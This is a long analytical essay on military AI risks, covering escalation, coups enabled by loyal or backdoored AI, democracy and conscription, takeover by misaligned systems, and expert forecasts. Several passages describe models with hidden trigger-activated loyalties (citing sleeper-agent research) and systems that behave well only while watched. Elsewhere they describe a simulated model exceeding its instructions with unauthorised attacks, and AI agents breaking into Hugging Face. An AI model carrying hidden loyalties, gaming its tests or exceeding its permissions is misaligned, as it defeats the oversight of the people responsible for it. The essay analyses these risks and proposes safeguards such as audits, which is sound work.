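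History gives this argument some support. Horowitz describes how Union generals in the American Civil War distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles, although the technology was ready, and how the delay probably made their army less effective. The Union still won, so the example is better evidence that slow adoption weakens an army than that it loses wars. In a *Foreign Affairs* article quoted by the Atlantic Council, Laura Resnik Samotin, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn say that the United States could move too slowly and let competitors overtake it, or move too fast and build systems that cause deadly accidents. They consider moving too slowly the larger risk.

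Horowitz has done as much as anyone to explain how AI could cause escalation, yet he considers falling behind a greater risk than moving too fast to be safe. These positions are compatible because he and his co-authors also insist that AI must be safe to be effective, so their argument supports faster testing and training as much as faster deployment.

Rushing to deploy military AI can also cause the defeat it is meant to prevent. Horowitz has warned that fighting at machine speed can make a country lose sooner as well as win sooner, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns that systems fielded without enough testing could also cause accidents that escalate a conflict. People who fear falling behind can answer that armies learn to use a weapon only by fielding it, as Ukraine has. That is a good argument for drones and air defences, but a poor one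 for nuclear warning systems, where nobody can learn from repeated failures.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides disagree partly about facts: how much human approval slows a force, whether a state that falls behind can catch up, whether rivals would match restraint or exploit it, and whether machines will make fewer fatal mistakes than soldiers. Trials and experience could settle parts of these questions, although armies keep much of the evidence secret.

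Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. If a trial proved that autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as human soldiers did, some people would feel obliged to use them. Others would still object that a machine should never decide to kill a person, or that victims' families are entitled to have a human answer for the death. People also differ over how much risk a government may impose on foreigners to protect its own citizens.

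The ranking of risks can depend entirely on how bad defeat would be, which is partly a question of fact and partly one of values. Suppose waiting for safer systems raises the chance of losing a war by five percentage points, and nuclear war would be 100 times as bad as losing. Waiting is still better if haste raises the chance of nuclear war by more than 0.05 points, or one in 2,000. If losing means conquest and mass murder, and nuclear war is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 2.5 points. Nobody can measure a change of one in 2,000 in the risk of nuclear war, so people who disagree about how bad defeat would be can each find the evidence consistent with their policy.

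The table gives a rough comparison of the dangers. The entries are judgements from the evidence above, not measurements.

| Danger | Likelihood | Scale | Can it be reversed? | Most important missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation at machine speed | Low today, higher once rivals deploy fast autonomous forces near each other | From one clash to a major war | Yes, if leaders can stop the fighting early | How rival systems behave when they meet |
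| Nuclear war through AI errors or delegation | Very low in any one year | Millions of deaths or more | No | Which tasks nuclear states have given to AI |
| Unlawful civilian deaths | Already occurring | From a few deaths to thousands | Not for the victims, but armies can change their practice | Error rates of soldiers and machines in the same conditions |
| Attacks by armed groups | High for small attacks, low for very large ones | Usually tens or hundreds of deaths | Defences can improve, but the knowledge will remain | How much autonomy adds to existing drones |
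| Defeat by a rival that automates first | Low for large nuclear powers, higher for exposed small states | From lost territory to occupation | Sometimes | How long a military lead in AI lasts |

Ranking risks by likelihood times scale does not produce a stable order. If AI adds one chance in 10,000 a year of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, which could exceed the toll from mistaken drone strikes. At one chance in a million, the expected toll falls to 100 deaths a year. Both probabilities are guesses that informed people could defend. Black, Eken and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, a study for the British government, similarly found "deep uncertainty" about the effects of military AI and advised revising any order of priorities as the evidence improves.

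The military drawbacks of a precaution are easier to judge than the size of the danger it addresses. A state with well-hidden submarines gives up almost nothing by keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, and the harm this might prevent is irreversible. Nuclear command is therefore the best place to begin, even for someone who thinks nuclear war is very unlikely. Requiring human approval for every shot in air defence would have far greater drawbacks, because the delay could kill the people the defence protects. Autonomous attacks on people in towns are the hardest case, because both the military disadvantage of a ban and the number of civilians it would save are uncertain.

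## The case for putting political risks first

A government could guard against escalation and nuclear accidents and still use automated forces against its own citizens. Some researchers therefore think military AI's most serious effect would be on who holds power inside a country. Rulers have always needed many people to carry weapons for them, and those people can refuse an order, stall or change sides. A ruler whose forces consist mostly of machines would need far fewer people to cooperate.

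### When soldiers refuse

The behaviour of ordinary troops has decided several famous crises.

| Crisis | What the troops did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Petrograd, March 1917 | Fired on crowds one day and mutinied the next | The tsar abdicated three days after the mutiny |
| Algiers, April 1961 | Conscripts refused to follow rebel French generals | The coup collapsed within days |
| Santiago, September 1973 | Conscripts helped to carry out the coup | Military rule until 1990 |
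| Beijing, June 1989 | One general refused to lead his troops into the city, but other officers obeyed | The army killed hundreds of people or more, and the Communist Party kept power |
| Moscow, August 1991 | Elite units did not storm the parliament building | The coup collapsed in three days |
| Seoul, December 2024 | Entered the parliament building but did not drag lawmakers out | Parliament voted down martial law within hours |

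Troops don't have to mutiny to stop a seizure of power. South Korea's Constitutional Court attributed parliament's quick vote partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively. But soldiers' reluctance often fails to stop one. In Beijing, the party replaced the general who refused and sent in enough other units. These cases are well known, so they can't show how often soldiers refuse.

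Civilians can stop a coup too. In March 1920, rebel troops took Berlin while most of the German army stood aside. Civil servants refused to cooperate, millions of workers went on strike, and the coup lasted less than a week. A ruler with robot soldiers would still depend on people to run power stations, railways and tax offices, unless AI did most of that work as well.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

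Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the most detailed version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought. They describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

The first way to seize power is to openly build loyalty to a leader into AI systems. A head of state could order that military AI obey the commander-in-chief, which sounds like an ordinary chain of command. But as machines replace soldiers, fewer people can block an illegal order. Davidson and his co-authors point out that machines would not have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

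A simple calculation shows what changes. Suppose that a plot needs ten units, and that each unit's commander has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is

$$0.9^{10}\approx 35\%.$$

If all ten units are drones running the same software, the plotters need to control only that software. Soldiers watch what others do, so their refusals aren't independent either, but the plotters can't settle them all in advance by changing one program.

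The second route is a hidden loyalty. A few people at an AI company, or a foreign spy, could train a model to behave normally until it receives a signal and then to serve them. If the armed forces later installed the model in many weapons, the plotters would control those weapons without holding military rank. The danger grows if AI takes over AI research, because fewer employees would be able to notice the hidden loyalty, and the model could pass it on to the models it helps to build.

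Hubinger and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that part of this is technically possible. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to find a well-chosen signal, since a sequence of six random words from a list of 2,000 has about 6 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. But inserting a flaw into code is much simpler than carrying out a coup, which would require a model to recognise its opportunity and pursue a long plan without being detected.

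The third route is exclusive access to advanced AI. Leaders of a company or a government project could keep their best systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computer networks or design weapons. They would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that would not resign or talk to journalists.

A short lead in AI might be more useful in a coup than in a war between great powers. A rival state with hidden submarines can retaliate even after losing every other contest, but a parliament has no such deterrent. Coups also usually succeed or fail within days, so a lead of a few months might be long enough. However, exclusive access to advanced AI would give a group this power only if AI became much more capable quickly, so this route depends on the same early assumptions as the argument for decisive military superiority. Open loyalty requires only reliable armed robots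 and a leader willing to misuse them, but it is also the route opponents can most easily anticipate.

### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers and governments to adopt explicit rules against using AI to seize power. They argue that military AI should follow the law and that no individual should be able to make it loyal to them personally. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, security that stops insiders from secretly altering models, and wider access to advanced capabilities so that other institutions can keep up with whoever runs the leading project. Buying military AI from several suppliers would also help, because one corrupted model would control only part of the force.

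Software that refused illegal orders could be a stronger check than soldiers, because it would refuse in every unit at once. But deciding which orders are illegal is difficult. South Korea's president claimed a constitutional power to declare martial law, and the Constitutional Court took four months to remove him. Soldiers at the parliament could stall while politicians argued, but a program would need instructions for when the law was in doubt. Generals would also hesitate to buy weapons that might reject a valid order in battle, and an enemy could try to trigger refusals with false evidence.

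A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems. A country could ban AI-controlled weapons for its police and any troops it uses at home, but allow them against foreign armies. This would weaken its defences only slightly, but the rule's effectiveness would depend on how well the country kept the two forces separate, because drones that can reach the front can usually be flown to the capital too.

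Any of these rules would be easier to pass before the technology is ready, because politicians who don't know which party will control the first automated army have a reason to limit it. A leader who already commands such an army has much less reason to do so. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government may also reject limits set by a supplier.

### Mass armies and the right to vote

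If rulers share power because they need soldiers, political rights should have widened when armies grew. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and concluded that armies grew mainly because of railways. Before railways, armies had to feed themselves largely from the land they crossed, so an army of millions would have starved. Napoleon's France had about 800,000 soldiers in 1812, or 2.7% of its population. By 1918, the French army was more than six times as large and included over 15% of the population.

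Technology may then have helped to end the mass army. Onorato and colleagues found that great powers mobilised over one percentage point less of their populations after acquiring cruise missiles, which the study uses as a proxy for the ability to strike precisely from a distance. This result disappears when they leave out the two world wars, so it is much weaker than the result for railways. Still, it suggests that governments' need for large numbers of soldiers depends on technology and can end. Autonomous weapons could reduce that need further.

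The link to political rights is less clear. Democracies mobilised a larger share of their people, but Onorato and colleagues read this as some evidence that rights make mobilisation easier, which is the reverse of the claim that mobilisation produces rights.

*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested that claim directly by comparing countries with and without conscription in the years before all men could vote. The sample covers 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions of male suffrage. The table gives the estimated chance of an extension in a given year.

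| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

If those chances held throughout a four-year war, a country with conscription would have about a 40% chance of extending the vote, compared with 6% for a country without it. Ingesson and colleagues also found that conscription did not make extensions of the vote to women alone more likely. Since few countries conscripted women, this makes it less likely that a general trend towards wider voting explains the result. But suffrage extensions are rare, and no statistical control can fully separate conscription from everything else that happens in a war.

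The study supports the theory that governments gave men the vote in return for risking their lives, but not the theory that rulers did so because they feared armed crowds of conscripts. That fear should have been greatest just after a war, when soldiers were coming home, and should have led to democratic reforms beyond the vote. Ingesson and colleagues found neither pattern. They also found that conscription does not protect democracies from coups. Argentina had conscription for most of the 20th century and still suffered coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

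The study gives two explanations. The first is that conscripts may support a coup, and those who oppose it may be unable to coordinate their refusal. The second is that conscript armies also need a large corps of professional officers, whose attitudes probably matter more than how the army recruits its privates. This suggests that replacing infantry with AI may weaken the check on rulers less than replacing officers would. But the study can't settle what would happen with machines, because it compares conscript and professional armies, and soldiers in both can refuse orders.

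Rights also seem to outlast the need that helped create them. Britain, the United States and France had all ended conscription by the early 2000s, and none took the vote away from the men it no longer drafted. But those governments still needed taxpayers, workers and volunteers. There is no historical precedent for a state that needed none of them.

### Wars without coffins

Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could also weaken the public's influence over foreign wars. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that leaders will find it politically easier to start a war if few of their own citizens die in it. An invasion of a weak opponent would meet less protest at home. The paper also expects more small clashes between equal powers, which might grow into larger wars.

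Making the weapons more accurate, the usual remedy, doesn't address this problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons cause no more civilian deaths than soldiers would, and still think the danger grows as the weapons improve. Suppose a war kills 5,000 of the attacker's soldiers and 50,000 people on the other side. If machines cut the attacker's losses to 500, deaths per war fall from 55,000 to 50,500. That saving disappears if the country fights 9% more wars. If it fights twice as many, its own total losses are still 80% lower than before, so its voters may think the policy is working.

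Polling supports part of the argument. The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in a 2011 survey experiment that Americans were less willing to support a war if it involved conscription, largely out of self-interest. So people do seem to consider who will have to fight.

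Public support for a war depends on more than casualties. *Success Matters* (Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler, 2005) found that Americans would tolerate substantial casualties in Iraq if they expected to win. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) used survey experiments and found that drones affected Americans' support for using force, but that the effect varied with the circumstances. Drones are also a limited test of how reducing the risk to soldiers changes support, because piloted aircraft already let rich states attack weak ones at little risk. Robots that could occupy a city would remove a much larger risk than drones have.

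Low casualties have also weakened legal limits on war. American law generally requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the bombing of Libya passed that limit in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the campaign did not count as "hostilities", partly because American forces faced little danger. That argument would apply even more strongly to a war fought by robots.

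However, there is evidence that uncrewed weapons can limit escalation. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through crises in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft, and found that they were more restrained after losing a drone. After Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, Donald Trump called off a planned strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Uncrewed weapons may therefore make clashes more common but each clash less likely to grow. Which effect is larger probably depends on the opponent. A state that loses only drones can wait before responding, but people under attack from robots lose relatives, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect some of them to turn to terrorism because they can't impose losses on the battlefield.

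Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend requiring a significant human presence on the battlefield to keep going to war politically difficult. This would expose soldiers to danger that machines could spare them, partly to discourage their own government from fighting. Few ministers could defend that to a soldier's family, and casualty aversion is already one of the main reasons to automate. Their other proposals, such as independent observers in command centres and detailed public reports on how armies use autonomous weapons, are easier to accept. Requiring legislatures to approve robotic campaigns on the same terms as any other war would also restore some control without putting anyone in danger.

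### When nobody controls the machines

The arguments so far are based on the assumption that the machines obey somebody. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that conflict with what people want. It classifies autonomous weapons under misuse. But a misaligned system could do much more harm if armed forces already depended on it.

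In most accounts of an AI takeover, a system that starts without weapons has to hack, bribe or persuade its way to physical power. A military could remove that obstacle by giving the system control of drones, communications and arms factories. The system might behave well in every test, either because the tests resemble its training or because it can tell that people are watching. By the time it resisted an order, there might be too few human soldiers left to stop it.

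In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for ranking AI takeover as the first danger. They think nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, so neither a democracy, a dictator nor a company would stay in charge after building one, and it hardly matters which of them does. A coup could also make an AI takeover easier, because a would-be dictator has to trust AI with the use of force and has reasons to dismiss the officials who might have noticed that something was wrong.

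Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the sceptics' reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect organisations to give AI important tasks only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, so that people find most failures early. This describes aviation and medicine well but fits war less well, because armies have little chance to practise large wars and may hurry to use AI if they fear a rival. The AISI simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks are evidence that a capable model can exceed its instructions, but much weaker evidence that one would plan over a long period to take power.

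Whether misuse or misalignment is the greater danger depends heavily on how well control methods work. Suppose developers have a 90% chance of learning to control advanced AI. If they succeed, there is a 10% chance that a group then seizes power, and if they fail, there is a 50% chance that AI takes over. The overall chance is then 9% for a human seizure of power and 5% for an AI takeover. If the chance of learning to control AI is only 80%, a human seizure has an 8% chance and an AI takeover 10%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest disagreement about a technical question can lead people to opposite priorities.

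Neither danger is clearly more severe than the other. Grey and Segerie class a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential risk alongside human extinction, because humanity could never recover its full potential. Many people would think extinction worse, since a regime that looks permanent may eventually collapse. An AI-run police force would make its collapse less likely, because the force could outlive the dictator and would not become disloyal to him.

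### One national programme or several

Measures against foreign enemies can increase these political risks. A single national AI programme could pool a country's chips and researchers, protect its models from spies more easily than several companies could, and work more carefully if it had no domestic competitors to beat. But it would also put the most powerful AI under one chain of command, creating the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues warn about.

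Suppose plotters have a 5% chance of gaining control of any one AI project. If a country has a single project, that is also their chance of controlling all its most advanced AI. With three equally good and independent projects, their chance of capturing at least one rises to about 14%, but their chance of capturing all three falls to one in 8,000. Splitting the work makes a partial seizure more likely but leaves others able to resist it. The advantage shrinks if one project is far ahead, since capturing that one may be enough. Three projects also give foreign spies three targets, and a race between them could lead each to neglect safety.

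In a 2024 essay, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed a single Western project, mainly because it could concentrate power dangerously. Someone who thinks that China is close behind, or that misaligned AI is the main threat, could reasonably favour one. A country could also centralise the computers and their security but divide control over them. For example, changes to a military model might require approval from officials who answer to different branches of government, and auditors appointed by the legislature might check the model for hidden loyalties.

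Such divided control interferes least with defence when decisions don't have to be made quickly. Choosing how to train a model, deciding which weapons may use it and giving auditors access take weeks or months, so requiring a second approval adds little delay. An order to intercept a missile can't wait for that approval. The hardest case is an attack that kills the political leadership, because a force that can keep fighting without instructions is harder for an enemy to defeat but also harder for a surviving parliament to stop.

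## Expert surveys and probability forecasts

There appears to be no sound forecast of when machines will carry out whole military operations without humans making the decisions to attack, or of how likely AI is to give one state a decisive military advantage. Forecasters have made numerical estimates for narrower questions, such as when a large country will field a fully autonomous weapon. Those estimates mean little without the exact wording of the question, because similar questions can produce answers decades apart.

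### Forecasts about weapons and disasters

The closest match is a question on Metaculus (2025), a website that combines its users' predictions. It asks when any G-20 member will field lethal AI weapons that attack with no human in the loop. In November 2025, the median forecast from only 17 contributors was May 2031, with a 25% chance of a date before late April 2029 and a 25% chance of one after July 2037.

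The date depends heavily on what counts as AI and as fielding. China, India, South Korea and Turkey, all G-20 members, bought the radar-hunting Harpy, so if its software counts as AI, the date could be decades in the past. The forecasters were presumably thinking of newer weapons. Even among those, Russia's self-targeting drones might qualify already, or only once Russia uses them routinely. Fielding such weapons would also fall far short of fully autonomous warfare.

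In Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty* (2021), 48 forecasters gave a 5% chance in October 2025 that the United States would sign a treaty prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons before 2031, down from 11% in late 2024. Both estimates are consistent with American conduct in Geneva, but they don't cover whether other states will agree to a treaty without the United States.

Metaculus users also gave an 80% chance that "slaughterbots" will kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035. The word comes from a 2017 film about tiny drones that hunt people. A more careful survey suggests this figure is too high, at least for a single large attack.

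That survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), collected answers in May and June 2026 from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting. It asked for the probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. For the experts, that implies a probability of roughly

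$$0.62 \times 0.50 = 31\%$$

by 2035. (Medians do not multiply exactly, so this is only a guide.) Metaculus users therefore gave slaughterbots alone more than twice the probability that these experts gave to AI disasters of every kind. The two might be compatible if Metaculus adds up deaths from many small attacks, while the institute's question requires a single event.

The panel's forecasters most often expected the disaster to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and then from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. The 62% is therefore not a forecast of autonomous war, because it includes those other causes as well as AI-assisted attacks, such as a single airstrike that kills 50 people in a building flagged by software.

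The institute also asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The answers depended strongly on how fast AI improves before 2030.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress here means AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. A war could cause such a catastrophe, but so could an engineered virus. The chance of military dominance could also be higher than these figures, because a state could dominate its rivals without killing hundreds of millions of people.

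Secrecy makes military questions hard to settle even after the event. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. military acknowledge using an autonomously operated drone* (2021) asked whether the U.S. military would admit within a year that such a drone had attacked a person. The platform suspended the question. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* tried to allow for secrecy. One of its questions asks whether the United States or China will have put a neural network into its nuclear command system before 2028, based on what is public in 2038. The delay gives evidence time to emerge, but nobody can learn from the result until then.

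### How different groups rank the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk. Each chose the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5%, a difference of fewer than ten people. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and between rounds the experts saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own.

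Ratings from the experts who knew each risk best were just as close, averaging 3.49 for weapons and cyberattacks and 3.47 for power centralisation on a severity scale of one to five. The experts also estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Without new precautions, they gave 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 18% for power centralisation. With practical, cost-effective precautions, the figures fell to 12% and 11%. These results do not show whether military or political risks should come first.

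Autonomous weapons are also only part of the first category, which includes cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so an expert who fears engineered viruses would choose the same answer as one who fears drone swarms.

Saeri and colleagues' 21% looks very high beside the Forecasting Research Institute's results. The institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the first AI disaster, if there is one, will come by 2031. That implies a probability of about 16% for a disaster of any kind by then, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion. The 21% covers only one category of harm, and its threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high.

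Several differences in method could explain this. Saeri and colleagues report averages, which a few very worried people can raise, while the institute reports medians. Their definition of catastrophe includes civilisation-scale damage to democracy or human rights, and the institute's question does not. They also warn that their experts are not tested forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried.

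AI researchers in general have somewhat different concerns. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. More than half thought that six scenarios, including misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality, deserved substantial or extreme concern. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the concerns they raised most often were concentrated power and rapid progress in secret.

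Foreign policy experts also emphasise politics. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report these experts' views on the world in 2035.

| Group | What the survey asked | Leading answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | Which three risks concern you most until 2030? | Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, disinformation |
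| Leading AI researchers (Field and colleagues) | Open interviews about automated AI research | Concentrated power, secret progress |
| Foreign policy experts (Brandt and Segal) | Concerns about AI and the global order in 2035 | Job disruption, democratic backsliding, AI companies gaining power over their regulators |
| AI experts and superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | What would cause an AI disaster? | Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, then military systems |

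Much of the disagreement comes from how the questions are asked. People who have just discussed automated research will naturally think of secret laboratories, and a question about sudden disasters excludes gradual democratic decline. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about that decline separately. Its median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected more backsliding pointed to surveillance, censorship and repression, so the figure is not an estimate of the likelihood of coups by automated armies.

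Most of the national security practitioners surveyed for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they personally find acceptable. They named speed of response as the largest gap in defending against AI threats, and disagreed about whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026 (Institute for Security and Technology, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) and closed just before it became public that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, paid for the survey, which is a reason to check the wording of its questions but not to dismiss the answers.

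Some polls measure whether people approve of autonomous weapons rather than whether they expect them. In an Ipsos poll for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots around the end of 2020, about six in ten adults across 28 countries opposed using these weapons in war. But Horowitz found in survey experiments published in 2016 that Americans became more supportive if other countries were developing such weapons or if using them would protect American troops. A poll that mentions neither condition may overstate how much public resistance a government would meet in a real war.

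### Dates for AGI

When AGI arrives matters much more for military dominance than for autonomous weapons. Drones that choose their own targets don't need anything close to AGI, while most arguments for decisive superiority start with AI that can do the work of researchers and engineers.

Estimates of the date depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every human occupation could be fully automated by 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, even though the two events sound nearly the same, since an occupation consists of tasks.

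In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050, assuming that it happens before 2100. AI could transform weapons research well before it meets that standard in every occupation. Because the definition leaves out physical work, AI could also meet it long before robots can build an army.

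A recently published survey may report older opinions. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, summarises its findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but the researchers answered the survey in 2024.

Some answers are less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' method *FAQ* reports that four versions of a question about human extinction or a similar disaster produced median answers of 5% in three cases and 10% in the other. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey specified no mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replies that finding out whether most researchers consider the risk a concern is still worthwhile. Both have a point, but without a specified mechanism, nobody can work out how much of the 5% comes from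 war.

### Why estimates of decisive advantage diverge

Estimating the probability of decisive military advantage requires estimating the probability of each step toward it. Suppose a state must first gain a sufficient lead in AI, then turn that lead into usable forces before rivals catch up, and finally defeat nuclear retaliation. The ranges below are illustrative, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

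| Step | Sceptic | Believer | Believer's figure divided by sceptic's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient lead | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Conversion before rivals catch up | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Defeat of nuclear retaliation | 2% | 30% | 15 |
| All three | 0.02% | 7.5% | 375 |

Even the believer gives no step more than a 50% chance of success, yet the believer's final probability of 7.5% is 375 times the sceptic's 0.02%. A survey could summarise the experts' view using either of two averages. The ordinary average is about 3.8%, roughly half the believer's estimate. The geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference the same at any level, is about 0.4%.

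Existing surveys do little to narrow the first two ranges. In the survey that Brandt and Segal report, 46% of experts expected the ability to develop the most advanced AI to stay with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens. Because these are shares of experts rather than probabilities, the average probability the experts gave to spreading could be anything from 27% to 77%, assuming everyone in the majority thought it at least 50% likely and everyone in the minority thought it at most 50% likely. Even if only a few actors can build the best AI, two of them may be rivals with equally good models.

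Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the right answer only if each estimate assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. People often estimate each step separately instead, which produces large errors when the steps share a cause, such as very fast AI progress. Suppose there is a 20% chance that progress is very fast, and that the three steps then have chances of 70%, 70% and 40%, compared with 5%, 5% and 1% otherwise.

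| Step | Estimated separately | Given that earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient lead | 18% | 18% |
| Conversion | 18% | 56% |
| Defeat of retaliation | 8.8% | 39% |
| Product | 0.3% | 3.9% |

The second column is correct, and its product is almost 14 times that of the first. If a state has gained a large lead, progress is probably very fast, so the later steps are more likely to succeed than they seemed at the start.

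Success at one step can also make another less likely. A visible lead might frighten rivals into hiding more missiles and building more submarines. A country might have a 10% chance of defeating a rival's retaliation with its present arsenal, but only a 3% chance against the arsenal the rival would build in response. Ignoring that response would make the final estimate more than three times too high.

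Splitting a forecast into more steps also tends to lower the total probability, even when the event being forecast is the same, because people rarely say that a step is 95% certain. Someone might give conversion a 40% chance as a single step. If asked separately about design, factories, training and deployment, the same person might give each a 70% chance, which multiplies to 24%.

Leaving out other routes also makes the estimate too low. A rival might give in to threats without losing its nuclear weapons, or a cyberattack might disable its forces without the attacker having a broad lead in AI. Suppose the three-step route has a 1% chance, surrender to threats 2% and the cyberattack 1%. The combined chance is 4% if no two of them can happen together, but could be as low as 2% if the other routes succeed only in cases where threats would also have worked.

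An estimate also needs a deadline. If a sufficient lead requires AGI, two people who give AGI a 20% and a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 will give estimates for 2040 that differ by a factor of 3.5, even if they agree about everything else. Their estimates for 2100 might be the same.

### How good the forecasters have been

Forecasters have generally underestimated progress in AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a secondary source, reports that in one of the institute's tournaments, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI results that later occurred, and specialists gave 24.6%. The specialists clearly did better, though how poor these scores are depends on how finely the questions divided the possible results. But the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the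 median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The forecasts have also tended to shift towards earlier dates and larger effects. The 2047 date in the 2023 researcher survey was 13 years earlier than the previous year's answer to the same question. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040, and the superforecasters, who had started lower, raised theirs more. A good forecaster should be as likely to revise upwards as downwards, so repeated revisions in the same direction suggest the earlier forecasts were too conservative.

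Forecasters can underestimate what governments and companies will do with AI, which is a separate error from underestimating what AI can do. *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge* (Anthony, 2018) asked Metaculus users in July 2018 how many leading AI companies would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected about six, but only two companies made the promise, so the forecasters overestimated how much restraint companies would show within a few months. One question can't show that forecasters regularly make this error, and few questions about autonomous weapons have had a clear result.

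Evidence from other fields suggests that specialists may be more useful for some military questions than for others. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts* examined expert predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders, and accuracy fell faster with the length of the forecast on topics where expertise gave no advantage. The spread of autonomous weapons resembles nuclear proliferation in that specialists can track budgets, factories and test flights. A decisive advantage over every nuclear power has no precedent, so nobody has a track record of predicting one.

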